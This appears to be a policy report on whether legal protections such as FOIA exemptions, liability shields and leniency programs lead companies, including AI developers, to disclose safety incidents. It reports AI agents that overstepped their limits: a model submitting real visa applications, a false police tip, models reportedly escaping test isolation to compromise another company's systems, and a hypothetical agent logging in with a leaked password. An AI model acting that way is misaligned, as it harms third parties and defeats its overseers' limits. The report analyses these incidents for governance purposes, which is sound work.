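The institute may still have other ways to withhold its findings. Exemption 5 can cover drafts and internal advice. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing under the May agreements would take place in classified environments. If the parties signed a cooperative research agreement, the institute may also be able to withhold the joint results for five years.

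The institute can avoid some of these disputes by settling them in the contract. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* covers a research program that tests chatbots on tasks such as planning meals. NIST may redistribute the company's software and login credentials only as the agreement allows, but it may publish the chatbot's anonymized answers, its own scores and analysis. The institute would need to be more careful with a model that can break into networks, since a detailed log might help an attacker. It could still publish its results and withhold the dangerous details.

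### Fighting excessive claims

The company proposes redactions, but the agency decides on them, and a court can overrule the agency. If a confidentiality marking is obviously frivolous, the Commerce Department can skip the usual notice-and-objection process and give the company seven working days' warning before release. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. The developer can't keep all 28 pages secret just because three of them describe a proprietary testing method.

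In a lawsuit, the government usually has to produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The judge can also read the records in private. The Department of Justice describes several claims that failed for lack of evidence. One agency offered only its impression of how an industry treated the information, and another relied on unsworn company objections. A third tried to withhold a business address that was on the company's own website.

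A current case shows how far the government may try to go in withholding records. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the White House's unpublished framework for vetting AI models, dated July 31, 2026. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced a lawsuit to enforce the request. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly".

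Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The government cited Exemption 4 for 28 of them, which name the "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release, because the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. Both sides have precedents. In 2015 a court let Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a security program. But in 2023 the D.C. Circuit rejected the government's claim that contractors' names were commercial, because the government had not explained why they were.

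The government did not cite Exemption 4 for the seven-page framework itself, which is a government document. It cited Exemption 1, Exemption 5 and Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, in this case CISA 2015. The Exemption 3 claim looks weak, because CISA 2015 exempts the threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share, and a government policy on vetting models does not sound like either. The national-security claim under Exemption 1 may be stronger, but nobody outside the government can judge it from the index.

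Protect Democracy can afford to sue, but many requesters can't. If a requester wins, the government may have to pay the legal fees, but a company that marked too much as secret pays nothing. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill also has little reason to challenge their confidentiality claims. Unless someone requests a file, nobody may ever check whether the developer was right to call it confidential.

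## Do these protections make companies share more?

The public gives up something for each of these protections, whether it is a penalty the government could have imposed or a file a journalist could have read. The usual justification is that people would otherwise keep quiet. The best test would be to protect some companies at random and see whether they report more than similar companies without protection. Nobody appears to have tried this with ASRS or CISA 2015. The evidence on those two is mostly counts of reports before and after the rules changed, and opinions from people who use the programs. Researchers have better data on pollution, because factories in different states face the same federal environmental rules but get different protection when they report their own violations.

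### Pilots' reports to NASA

In his 1980 history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), Eisenbraun considered whether immunity was "the vital provision". Some of his best evidence that immunity was vital came from the FAA's near-miss reporting program of 1968 to 1971. After the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, it received too few reports to learn anything useful and abandoned the program.

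This comparison is fairly clean because the FAA ran the program both before and after the change. But the account has no figures, and Eisenbraun took it from testimony at the 1979 House hearing by people who wanted to keep the immunity in ASRS. The FAA had also just broken a promise, so pilots may have stopped reporting because they no longer trusted the agency rather than because they feared a particular penalty.

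Reporting rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA in 1976, according to the same hearing. Billings and colleagues counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. The designers had planned for 2,000 reports a year, but more than 5,000 a year arrived. By March 1979 there had been 16,000, of which more than 11,000 involved human error. But the tenfold rise started from a very low number and may be due as much to the move to NASA as to the immunity.

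Langhorne Bond, the FAA administrator who wanted to end the waiver, argued that reporting did not depend on it. He said that observers or third parties, who had no penalty of their own to fear, had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. But under the original waiver, a controller could describe a pilot's mistake without getting the pilot into trouble. The president of the controllers' union testified that controllers would be very reluctant to report candidly if they might implicate their colleagues.

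Eisenbraun also cited an estimate that only about 3% of reports concerned FAA enforcement matters. It seems to come from dividing the 175 reports that matched FAA queries by the roughly 5,500 that NASA received each year. If those matches came from only a third of the year's queries, as Eisenbraun's footnote suggests, the true share may have been closer to 10%. Either way, most people who filed a report never faced an FAA case over the incident. They may still have wanted the protection, because a pilot who has just missed an assigned altitude can't be sure whether a controller noticed.

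Protection also did not get everyone it covered to report. Of the first 14,000 or so reports NASA received, pilots sent 47.5% and controllers 44.5%. Most of the reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professionally flown aircraft. The waiver applied to other pilots too, but the ASRS advisory committee found that they did not know enough about the system.

The FAA's decision to narrow the waiver in July 1979 could have provided a second test, but Eisenbraun wrote too soon afterwards to have any counts. He thought separate reports from each crew member might let NASA's analysts make fewer telephone calls to fill in missing details. But the analysts were calling about 15–17% of reporters, roughly the same share as before, which is weak evidence that the reports had not changed much.

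Even a full count of reports would have been hard to interpret, because two pilots could report the same incident. Suppose crews reported 100 incidents a month under the old rules, filing one report for each. If they reported only 70 incidents under the new rules, but both pilots filed each time, NASA would have received 140 reports, or 40% more reports about 30% fewer incidents.

NASA's later figures show roughly 100,000 reports a year by the late 2010s, although the terms of the waiver had barely changed since the 1990s. The growth probably owes more to online forms and to airlines that forward their employees' reports than to the waiver. But the program still grew very large under the narrower waiver, which many of Bond's critics would not have predicted.

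ASRS was a large program, but people disagreed about how useful it was. Bond told the House subcommittee that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought it had given them no significant data they didn't already have. The advisory committee judged 97% of the data relevant to aviation safety. Neither side was neutral. Thousands of the reports probably changed nothing, but some clearly helped, including two that led the FAA to fix a serious hazard near Las Vegas. One dark night, a controller there cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave the pilot a heading. The pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report NASA had received about the area, and after NASA told the FAA, the agency changed its procedures there.

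### The government's automated sharing program

CISA 2015 gave companies the same protections from December 2015 until September 2025. During that time, participation in Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing program grew quickly and then collapsed. The figures below come from a 2025 audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, where "CISA" means the cybersecurity agency, not the statute. Non-federal participants include companies, industry groups, and state and foreign governments.

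| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

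Most of the drop in participation came a year before most of the drop in data. The number of participants fell from 304 to 150 in 2021, while the amount of data fell by 18%. In 2022, the number of participants fell by 15 and the amount of data fell by 92%.

Most of the 2022 drop happened because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing. Customer lawsuits were never a federal agency's main risk, so its departure is poor evidence about whether liability protection works for companies. More relevant evidence comes from 2021, when nearly half the non-federal participants left while the law still protected them, so protection alone was not enough to keep them.

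The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the data in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The total is the sum of the program's collections, so an indicator that appears in two of them probably counts twice.

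The 2020 peak may not be reliable either. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm that the volume had grown by 162% in a year. The cybersecurity agency had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 because it was short of staff, and it gave auditors contradictory and incomplete documents about how data moved through the system.

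Auditors in 2024 partly blamed the program's troubles on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep organizations that supply data, according to The Record. The 2022 audit focused on the quality of the data. Auditors interviewed eight participants, three federal and five non-federal, who generally said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. A bank might receive an internet address, for example, without learning why it was dangerous or whether criminals were still using it. Some indicators were false alarms, and a company that trusted them could block harmless traffic. Small companies and agencies often lacked the staff to put their own data into the required format.

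These problems reduce b, the term in the disclosure calculation for the benefit a company gets from taking part. They also take up staff time, which the calculation leaves out. Legal protection neither increases the benefit nor saves staff time, so a company with no fear of a lawsuit may still decide that the program isn't worth an engineer's time.

Fear of lawsuits was not among the main explanations in the 2022 or 2025 audits, but the auditors were unlikely to hear about it. Congress had told them to examine barriers between federal agencies, and they asked for feedback only from organizations that had already joined, which excluded any company that had stayed out on its lawyers' advice. In the 2025 audit, 10 of the 135 participants they approached replied. All 10 were private, and those the auditors interviewed called the program useful.

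The program's numbers also leave out much of the sharing that CISA 2015 protects. Companies can exchange indicators through industry groups or commercial security products, and some that left the program may have moved to those channels. The legal protections may not have caused the growth before 2020. Before the act, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The act led to the automated tools and protected the companies that used them. Some companies might have joined a free new service even without the protection.

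### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

The lapse of CISA 2015 on October 1, 2025 made a better test possible, because the protections ended while the sharing system stayed in place. A researcher could compare how much each company shared in September, during the six-week lapse, and after the act returned on November 12. No such count seems to be public. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), released in December 2025, covers only 2023 and 2024.

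Even with monthly figures, the comparison would have problems. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, and the same bill ended both, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* If sharing fell in October, the absence of government staff might have been the reason. Some companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively. The second lapse lasted only a few days, which was too short for most companies to change their habits.

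The closest thing to a measurement is a remark by Michael Daniel, the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that he told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. Daniel favors a longer renewal, so he had no obvious reason to play down the harm. But the companies he knows best belong to a group that exists to share threat data, so they would probably be among the last to stop. The act was also temporarily in force when he spoke.

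If he is right, the most likely explanation is that sharing a list of hostile internet addresses never carried much legal risk, so removing the protection changes few decisions. Legal protection could matter much more to a company deciding whether to describe its own security failures, but CISA 2015 mostly doesn't protect companies from the consequences of those failures.

Industry groups have predicted worse effects. The 35 that wrote to Congress in November argued that the speed at which defenders share "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides", according to Bureaucracy Times. They may be right, especially about companies that have not yet started sharing, but this is a forecast by groups that want the law renewed. Morrison Foerster advised that sharing remained lawful during the lapse but carried more legal risk, and that companies should involve their lawyers. Extra legal review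 could delay a warning even if the company eventually sends it, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) draws on a meeting held over several days with specialists from government, industry and universities. Several of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Bureaucracy Times reported that experts also blamed uncertainty over liability for companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. GAO listed better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers. The experts probably know what lawyers are telling companies, so their opinion deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how much more companies would share if Congress removed the uncertainty over liability.

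### Factories that report their own violations

Pilots and cybersecurity teams often report problems that nobody intends to punish, but a factory that reports its own pollution violations, like an airline that reports uninspected planes, risks a fine. The EPA's Audit Policy has offered such companies leniency since 1995. The agency waives the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly (within 21 days under the current version), fixes the problem and meets several other conditions. The EPA may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

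Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested what leads companies to use this policy. They built a dataset of disclosures under it and compared facilities that had disclosed violations with facilities that hadn't. Only some states had passed laws granting immunity for self-disclosed violations, so they could test whether this extra protection affected disclosure. They could also check whether regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against each facility.

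Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had statutory immunity. Using data on hazardous waste, Stafford (2007) likewise found in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* that facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose than those unlikely to be inspected.

These results fit the disclosure calculation. A recent inspection probably makes managers think that regulators will find the next violation too, which raises p, the chance of discovery. Immunity lowers E, and it is more likely to persuade a company to report when p is high. In the earlier example, where p was 0.2, the company would report if a new protection cut its legal costs by more than $8 million. If p were only 0.05, silence would cost $5 million, and the protection would have to cut legal costs by more than $23 million. A government that offers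 generous immunity but never inspects anyone may therefore get few reports.

The studies are observational, so other differences between facilities could explain part of the results. Regulators tend to inspect the factories they suspect, and those factories may have more violations to disclose. States with immunity laws may also differ from other states in their industries or their relations with business. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, but they can't see violations that companies kept secret. A factory that reports nothing may have obeyed the law, failed to look for problems, or hidden what it found.

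*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Self-reported violations were more likely to involve reporting requirements, such as failing to file a form, and less likely to involve emissions. Paperwork can matter, since people who live near a factory may rely on those forms to learn which chemicals it uses. But counting disclosures would give a late form and a toxic leak the same weight, despite the difference in severity.

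The comparison doesn't prove that companies were hiding their worst violations, though they may have been. An internal auditor can spot a missing form more easily than a faulty pollution control, and the Audit Policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm. Disclosing minor violations can also be strategic. Stafford found that facilities that reported their own violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and that those with poor records benefited most. A company could therefore report a few late forms partly to keep inspectors from finding more serious violations.

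Toffel and Short (2011) found more encouraging results in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Regulators shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed violations, but those companies later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. On average, then, the regulators' trust seems to have been justified. It is less clear whether disclosing caused the improvement. A company that has just hired a capable environmental manager might start reporting violations and reduce its pollution at the same time, and it might have reduced its pollution even without a promise of leniency.

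The EPA's Audit Policy gives companies another reason to report minor violations first, because it reduces the agency's penalty but doesn't stop neighbors from suing. For a form filed late, the penalty may be nearly the whole legal cost, so waiving it removes most of that cost. For a leak that has contaminated drinking water, the neighbors' claims could be far larger than any fine, and the company would still face them after reporting the leak.

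## What protects AI developers who disclose today?

No American law offers AI developers a protection as definite as the EPA's promise to waive part of a fine. A developer that reports a hazard today relies on contracts the public hasn't seen and on general laws about secrets and hacking threats. It must also follow state and European rules, which mostly require reports and then keep them private. In a memorandum dated December 7, 2026, the White House told federal agencies to encourage voluntary reporting, but only about cybersecurity, and left them to work out how.

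### The institute's agreements

The five developers that have agreements with the American institute are probably the most likely to report. When NIST announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it described joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. It did not mention confidentiality, or what the institute would do with evidence that a company had broken the law. The government does not seem to have published the text of any of the agreements, including the versions it later renegotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI.

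The agreements almost certainly contain some promise of confidentiality. A company would be very unlikely to lend the government a model with weakened safeguards without one, and a written assurance would help the company resist a FOIA request. But outsiders can't tell whether the institute must warn a developer before passing a finding to another agency or is free to share anything it finds.

Even a strict promise from the Commerce Department would cover only what its own staff do with a file. It couldn't limit the powers of the FTC, a state attorney general or a court. A memorandum of understanding may not be an enforceable contract, so a developer whose secrets leaked might be able to do little more than stop cooperating. The findings could also reach the British government, which has its own public-records law, because the American institute planned in 2024 to work closely with its British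 counterpart on the feedback it gave developers.

### The June 2026 testing framework

President Trump signed the order behind the voluntary testing framework on June 2, 2026. He had postponed it two weeks earlier over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes the reviewers of unreleased models as federal cybersecurity agencies, so the framework seems to focus more on hacking than on biological weapons.

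The order also calls for a clearinghouse where AI companies and agencies, including the Treasury and the Pentagon, can exchange information about potential vulnerabilities. Much of that information would probably count as threat indicators under CISA 2015, which bars lawsuits over sharing them. But the act generally requires companies to use Homeland Security's system when they send indicators to the government electronically, and it isn't clear whether using the clearinghouse would meet that requirement. The framework's text might settle this, but the White House has refused to release it.

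### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

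- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. (The law defines these risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.)
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
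- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are high. If a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless someone was hurt.

California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The state may still send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The larger developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and only officials with a specific need to know may see these summaries.

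The larger developers must also publish their safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact whatever they need to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

But SB 53 protects only the report itself, and only from public disclosure. It does not bar the state attorney general from using a report as evidence, or stop an injured person from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to report.

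New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. After passing it, the legislature rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53, and its rules on redaction and confidentiality largely follow that law's. The main difference for a company with a safety incident to report is the deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

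The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer their models in Europe. If a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

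The act does not set exact deadlines for these reports, but the code of practice that most leading developers have signed does. Signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other harms. They also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the European market.

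European officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential business information private under Article 78 of the act. The Commission may refuse public requests for its documents if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine, but, as in California, the law doesn't promise leniency for reporting.

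### Anthropic's visa applications

Few developers have tested how the federal government treats companies that disclose problems as publicly as Anthropic did in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts what the company disclosed. During an evaluation, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

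Anthropic itself reported this to the government, along with several other unintended actions. In one, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

The complaint was fair, but it combines two failures. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, and then perhaps a week or two to report it. Under a deadline like the one for pilots' reports to NASA, Anthropic's protection would probably depend on whether it should have noticed the tip sooner. A deadline that ran only from the event would punish a company for poor monitoring, but would also give it less reason to report anything it found late.

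The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding immediate notice of incidents and telling developers to repair any damage promptly. Its leaders added in a statement that week that they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force did not say what would happen to a company that kept quiet. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, according to a White House account that Stan cites. A presidential task force can't create a legal duty to report on its own, so the demand probably has no more legal force than a request. Developers still have good reason to comply. One of the task force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC. Another, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael,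 got the job of designing a system to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA (here the cybersecurity agency) published advice, co-written with CAISSI, on what to do when a model misbehaves in training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into those actions, but it probably covers the visa applications.

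Hoefer adds that the agencies want to hear about near misses, and that they ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and write reports afterwards. This is sensible engineering advice, but following it creates the documents that a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to have, and voluntary guidance can't keep them out of court. Hoefer makes the same point about candid reports in general, which may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time.

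### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer, before Anthropic's October disclosure, so the disclosure can't have caused it. The agency's October subpoenas don't look like punishment for Anthropic's openness either, since OpenAI received one too. The disclosure may still have affected what the FTC asked for later.

The investigation is still relevant to a company deciding what to write down, because its notes for a report to the institute could easily fall within the FTC's request for documents on security incidents. The FTC Act exempts subpoenaed documents from FOIA. Journalists may therefore find it harder to get a developer's incident files from the FTC than from the institute, but the FTC can use those files to build a case.

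### Whom the new leniency covers

The task force softened its approach when it met again on November 12, but accounts differ on whom it wanted to help. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, says that agencies should limit liability for at least 12 months for AI companies that report security incidents. If that account is right, the task force wanted to offer the protection that Anthropic had lacked a month earlier.

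The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group better placed to know, wrote instead that the task force wanted to limit regulatory liability for companies *affected by* AI-driven cyberattacks. Its summary, in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), says that agencies should give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted to protect operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action, arguing that advances in AI may have made existing security standards outdated.

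EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which relays Reuters, covers a meeting where task force members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. At the same meeting, Michael described progress on standards for AI developers, including how they should report safety incidents. The blog post seems to have merged the two subjects. EconoTimes adds that Reuters described possible approaches, not a new rule or legal protection.

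The White House turned the advice into an instruction in its memorandum of December 7. It told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities applicable to cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting", according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies should then take any lawful and necessary steps to encourage companies to share information with the government and with one another.

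*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that agencies have 12 months for this work, which extends to incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies must still fix the flaws they report. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean article that also cites Bloomberg, adds that the review covers both individuals and companies that find a vulnerability or incident and report it to help with recovery or prevention.

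Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, called the memo a message to "the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors" (The News International, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*, 2026). "Other sectors" is broad enough to include AI developers.

How much the memo helps a company seems to depend more on what the company reports than on what kind of company it is. An AI developer that reports a break-in to its own network is reporting a cybersecurity incident, just as a bank would be. The memo helps the same developer much less if it reports that its model is good at biology, because that isn't a cybersecurity matter. A report that its model broke into somebody else's website falls in between. The break-in is a cybersecurity incident for the website's owner, but the developer is the source of it, and the November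 advice was mainly about victims.

For now, even the bank has little protection to rely on. The White House has told agencies to review their rules, but no company can know what protection it will get until a particular agency announces it.

### Why a memorandum can't stop a lawsuit

The News International calls the memo a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew CISA 2015. The memo can replace only part of the act. A president can tell federal officials how to use the discretion the law gives them, and courts seldom force an agency to bring an enforcement case. So if the White House persuades a regulator to overlook failings that a company reports, the company escapes the penalty.

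A customer who sues over stolen data, on the other hand, relies on a right created by state law or a federal statute. The president can't repeal either one. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. A president would need the same kind of authority to take away people's right to sue. Congress can take that right away, as it did in CISA 2015 for lawsuits over sharing threat indicators.

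For the same reason, a memo can't give companies an antitrust exemption that binds private plaintiffs, create a new FOIA exemption, or require a judge to exclude a report from evidence. It doesn't bind state attorneys general either.

Agency promises can also change. A new administration could withdraw the memo, or an agency could end its leniency after 12 months. A company that had relied on a published promise would have some defense if the agency broke it. In United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp. (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river could argue that the government's regulations had misled it. But few lawyers would want to depend on that argument, and it would not help against a private plaintiff.

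### Three disclosures under current law

Suppose that a large American developer, which has an agreement with CAISSI, has three things it could report.

Hackers used a contractor's stolen password to start copying the weights of an AI developer's newest model. An alarm stopped the transfer after 4% of the file. Company policy required a second login check on the contractor's account, but nobody had switched it on.

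Six weeks before another model's release, testers found that it could guide untrained people through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Two safeguards failed to prevent this.

In a test, an AI agent was supposed to fill in a practice building-permit form. Instead, it found a county's real website, logged in with a password someone had left in a public file, and submitted 15 applications. County staff spent three days sorting them out.

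| | Attempted theft of weights | Biology test result | Action on the county's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does SB 53 require an incident report? | No, because nobody was hurt | No | Probably not |
| Does the October demand cover it? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Does CISA 2015 protect sharing it? | Yes, for the technical details | No | Perhaps, for a few technical details |
| Does the December memo cover it? | Yes, once agencies act | Probably not | Unclear |
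| Could people it harms still sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Information about the attempted theft has the best protection. The hackers' internet addresses and their method of getting in are threat indicators, and the missing login check is probably a security vulnerability, which also counts as one. Nobody could successfully sue the developer for sharing these through Homeland Security's system. The system automatically passes them to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, and the developer may then discuss them with CAISSI directly. If the developer emails CAISSI first, it may lose this protection from lawsuits.

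The explanation of why nobody switched on the login check is probably not an indicator. The developer could include it in a voluntary report to the cybersecurity agency under the 2022 incident-reporting law, which keeps such reports out of court. It isn't clear whether a company can rely on that protection before the agency's final rule takes effect. Either way, if the hackers also took customers' conversations, the customers could sue over the login check and use the company's own records to prove it was off.

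SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public-records requests, but an attempted theft that hurts nobody doesn't count as a critical safety incident. A developer that voluntarily reports such an attempt to California may have to rely on the state's general exemptions to keep the report private.

For the biology result, nearly all the protection comes from keeping information secret. CAISI can probably withhold the developer's unpublished test data under Exemption 4, and it might be able to classify its own findings. When the developer releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but the developer may leave out details that would help someone grow the virus. In Europe, the developer would give the AI Office a fuller account before the model went on sale, and Article 78's confidentiality rules would cover that account.

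No federal rule rewards the developer for telling CAISI six weeks early, though, and none seems to require it. If the developer releases the model with weak repairs and someone uses it to start an outbreak, the victims' families can request the developer's report on the two failed safeguards and show it to a jury. The government could also respond to the report by restricting the model, as it did with Anthropic's two newest models in June, and a promise limiting liability for reporting wouldn't prevent that.

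The developer's position is least certain in the case of the county's website, even though the administration has demanded to hear about such incidents. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not make clear who is responsible when an agent hacks someone. Lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the FTC's powers or new legislation. Their examples are more serious than an incident involving permit applications. EconoTimes notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal tests and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

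The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. The first time an agent gets in, the developer can reasonably answer that it intended only to fill in a practice form. But if its agents had already done something similar in May and the developer kept running the same test, a prosecutor could argue that it knew what would happen. The developer's own incident reports would show when it learned of the problem.

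The county could also sue for the cost of the three days' work, perhaps by claiming negligence. CISA 2015 might protect the developer for telling the county which account the agent used, but it offers no defense to a claim over the intrusion itself. If the developer had followed the government's advice and written a thorough root-cause analysis, the county's lawyers would probably ask for it. The developer could withhold the analysis as privileged only if it was written mainly to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, and an engineering report written to fix the agent usually doesn't qualify.

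## What new protections have been proposed for AI developers, and who objects?

The developer whose agent broke into the county's website might want a law that stops the county from suing, but it might accept a narrower one that keeps its root-cause analysis out of court. The main American proposals deal with lawsuits over harm or with cooperation between companies. Few, if any, would protect only a company's report to an AI institute.

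### Immunity in return for published documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It covers mistakes that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), the developer would be "immune from civil liability for errors generated by an artificial intelligence product" if it met three conditions:

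1. Before deployment, it published a model card covering the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards, and it kept the card up to date.
2. It did the same with a model specification, which sets out how the developer has instructed the product to behave.
3. It gave professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

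The developer could redact the specification only to protect "trade secrets unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product", and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets developers withhold trade secrets whether or not they concern safety.

Suppose a developer sells hospitals a system that suggests drug doses, and warns in its documentation that the system sometimes confuses two children's medicines. A doctor overlooks the warning, and the wrong dose injures a child. The family could still sue the doctor, but it could hold the developer liable only by proving recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

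The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it discovered on March 1 that the system also misread patients' weights, it would have until March 31 to add a warning. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for any harm its failure to warn caused. But a family whose child was injured on March 20 would still have to prove something like recklessness, and a month is a long time for hospitals to keep using a system with a fault its maker knows about.

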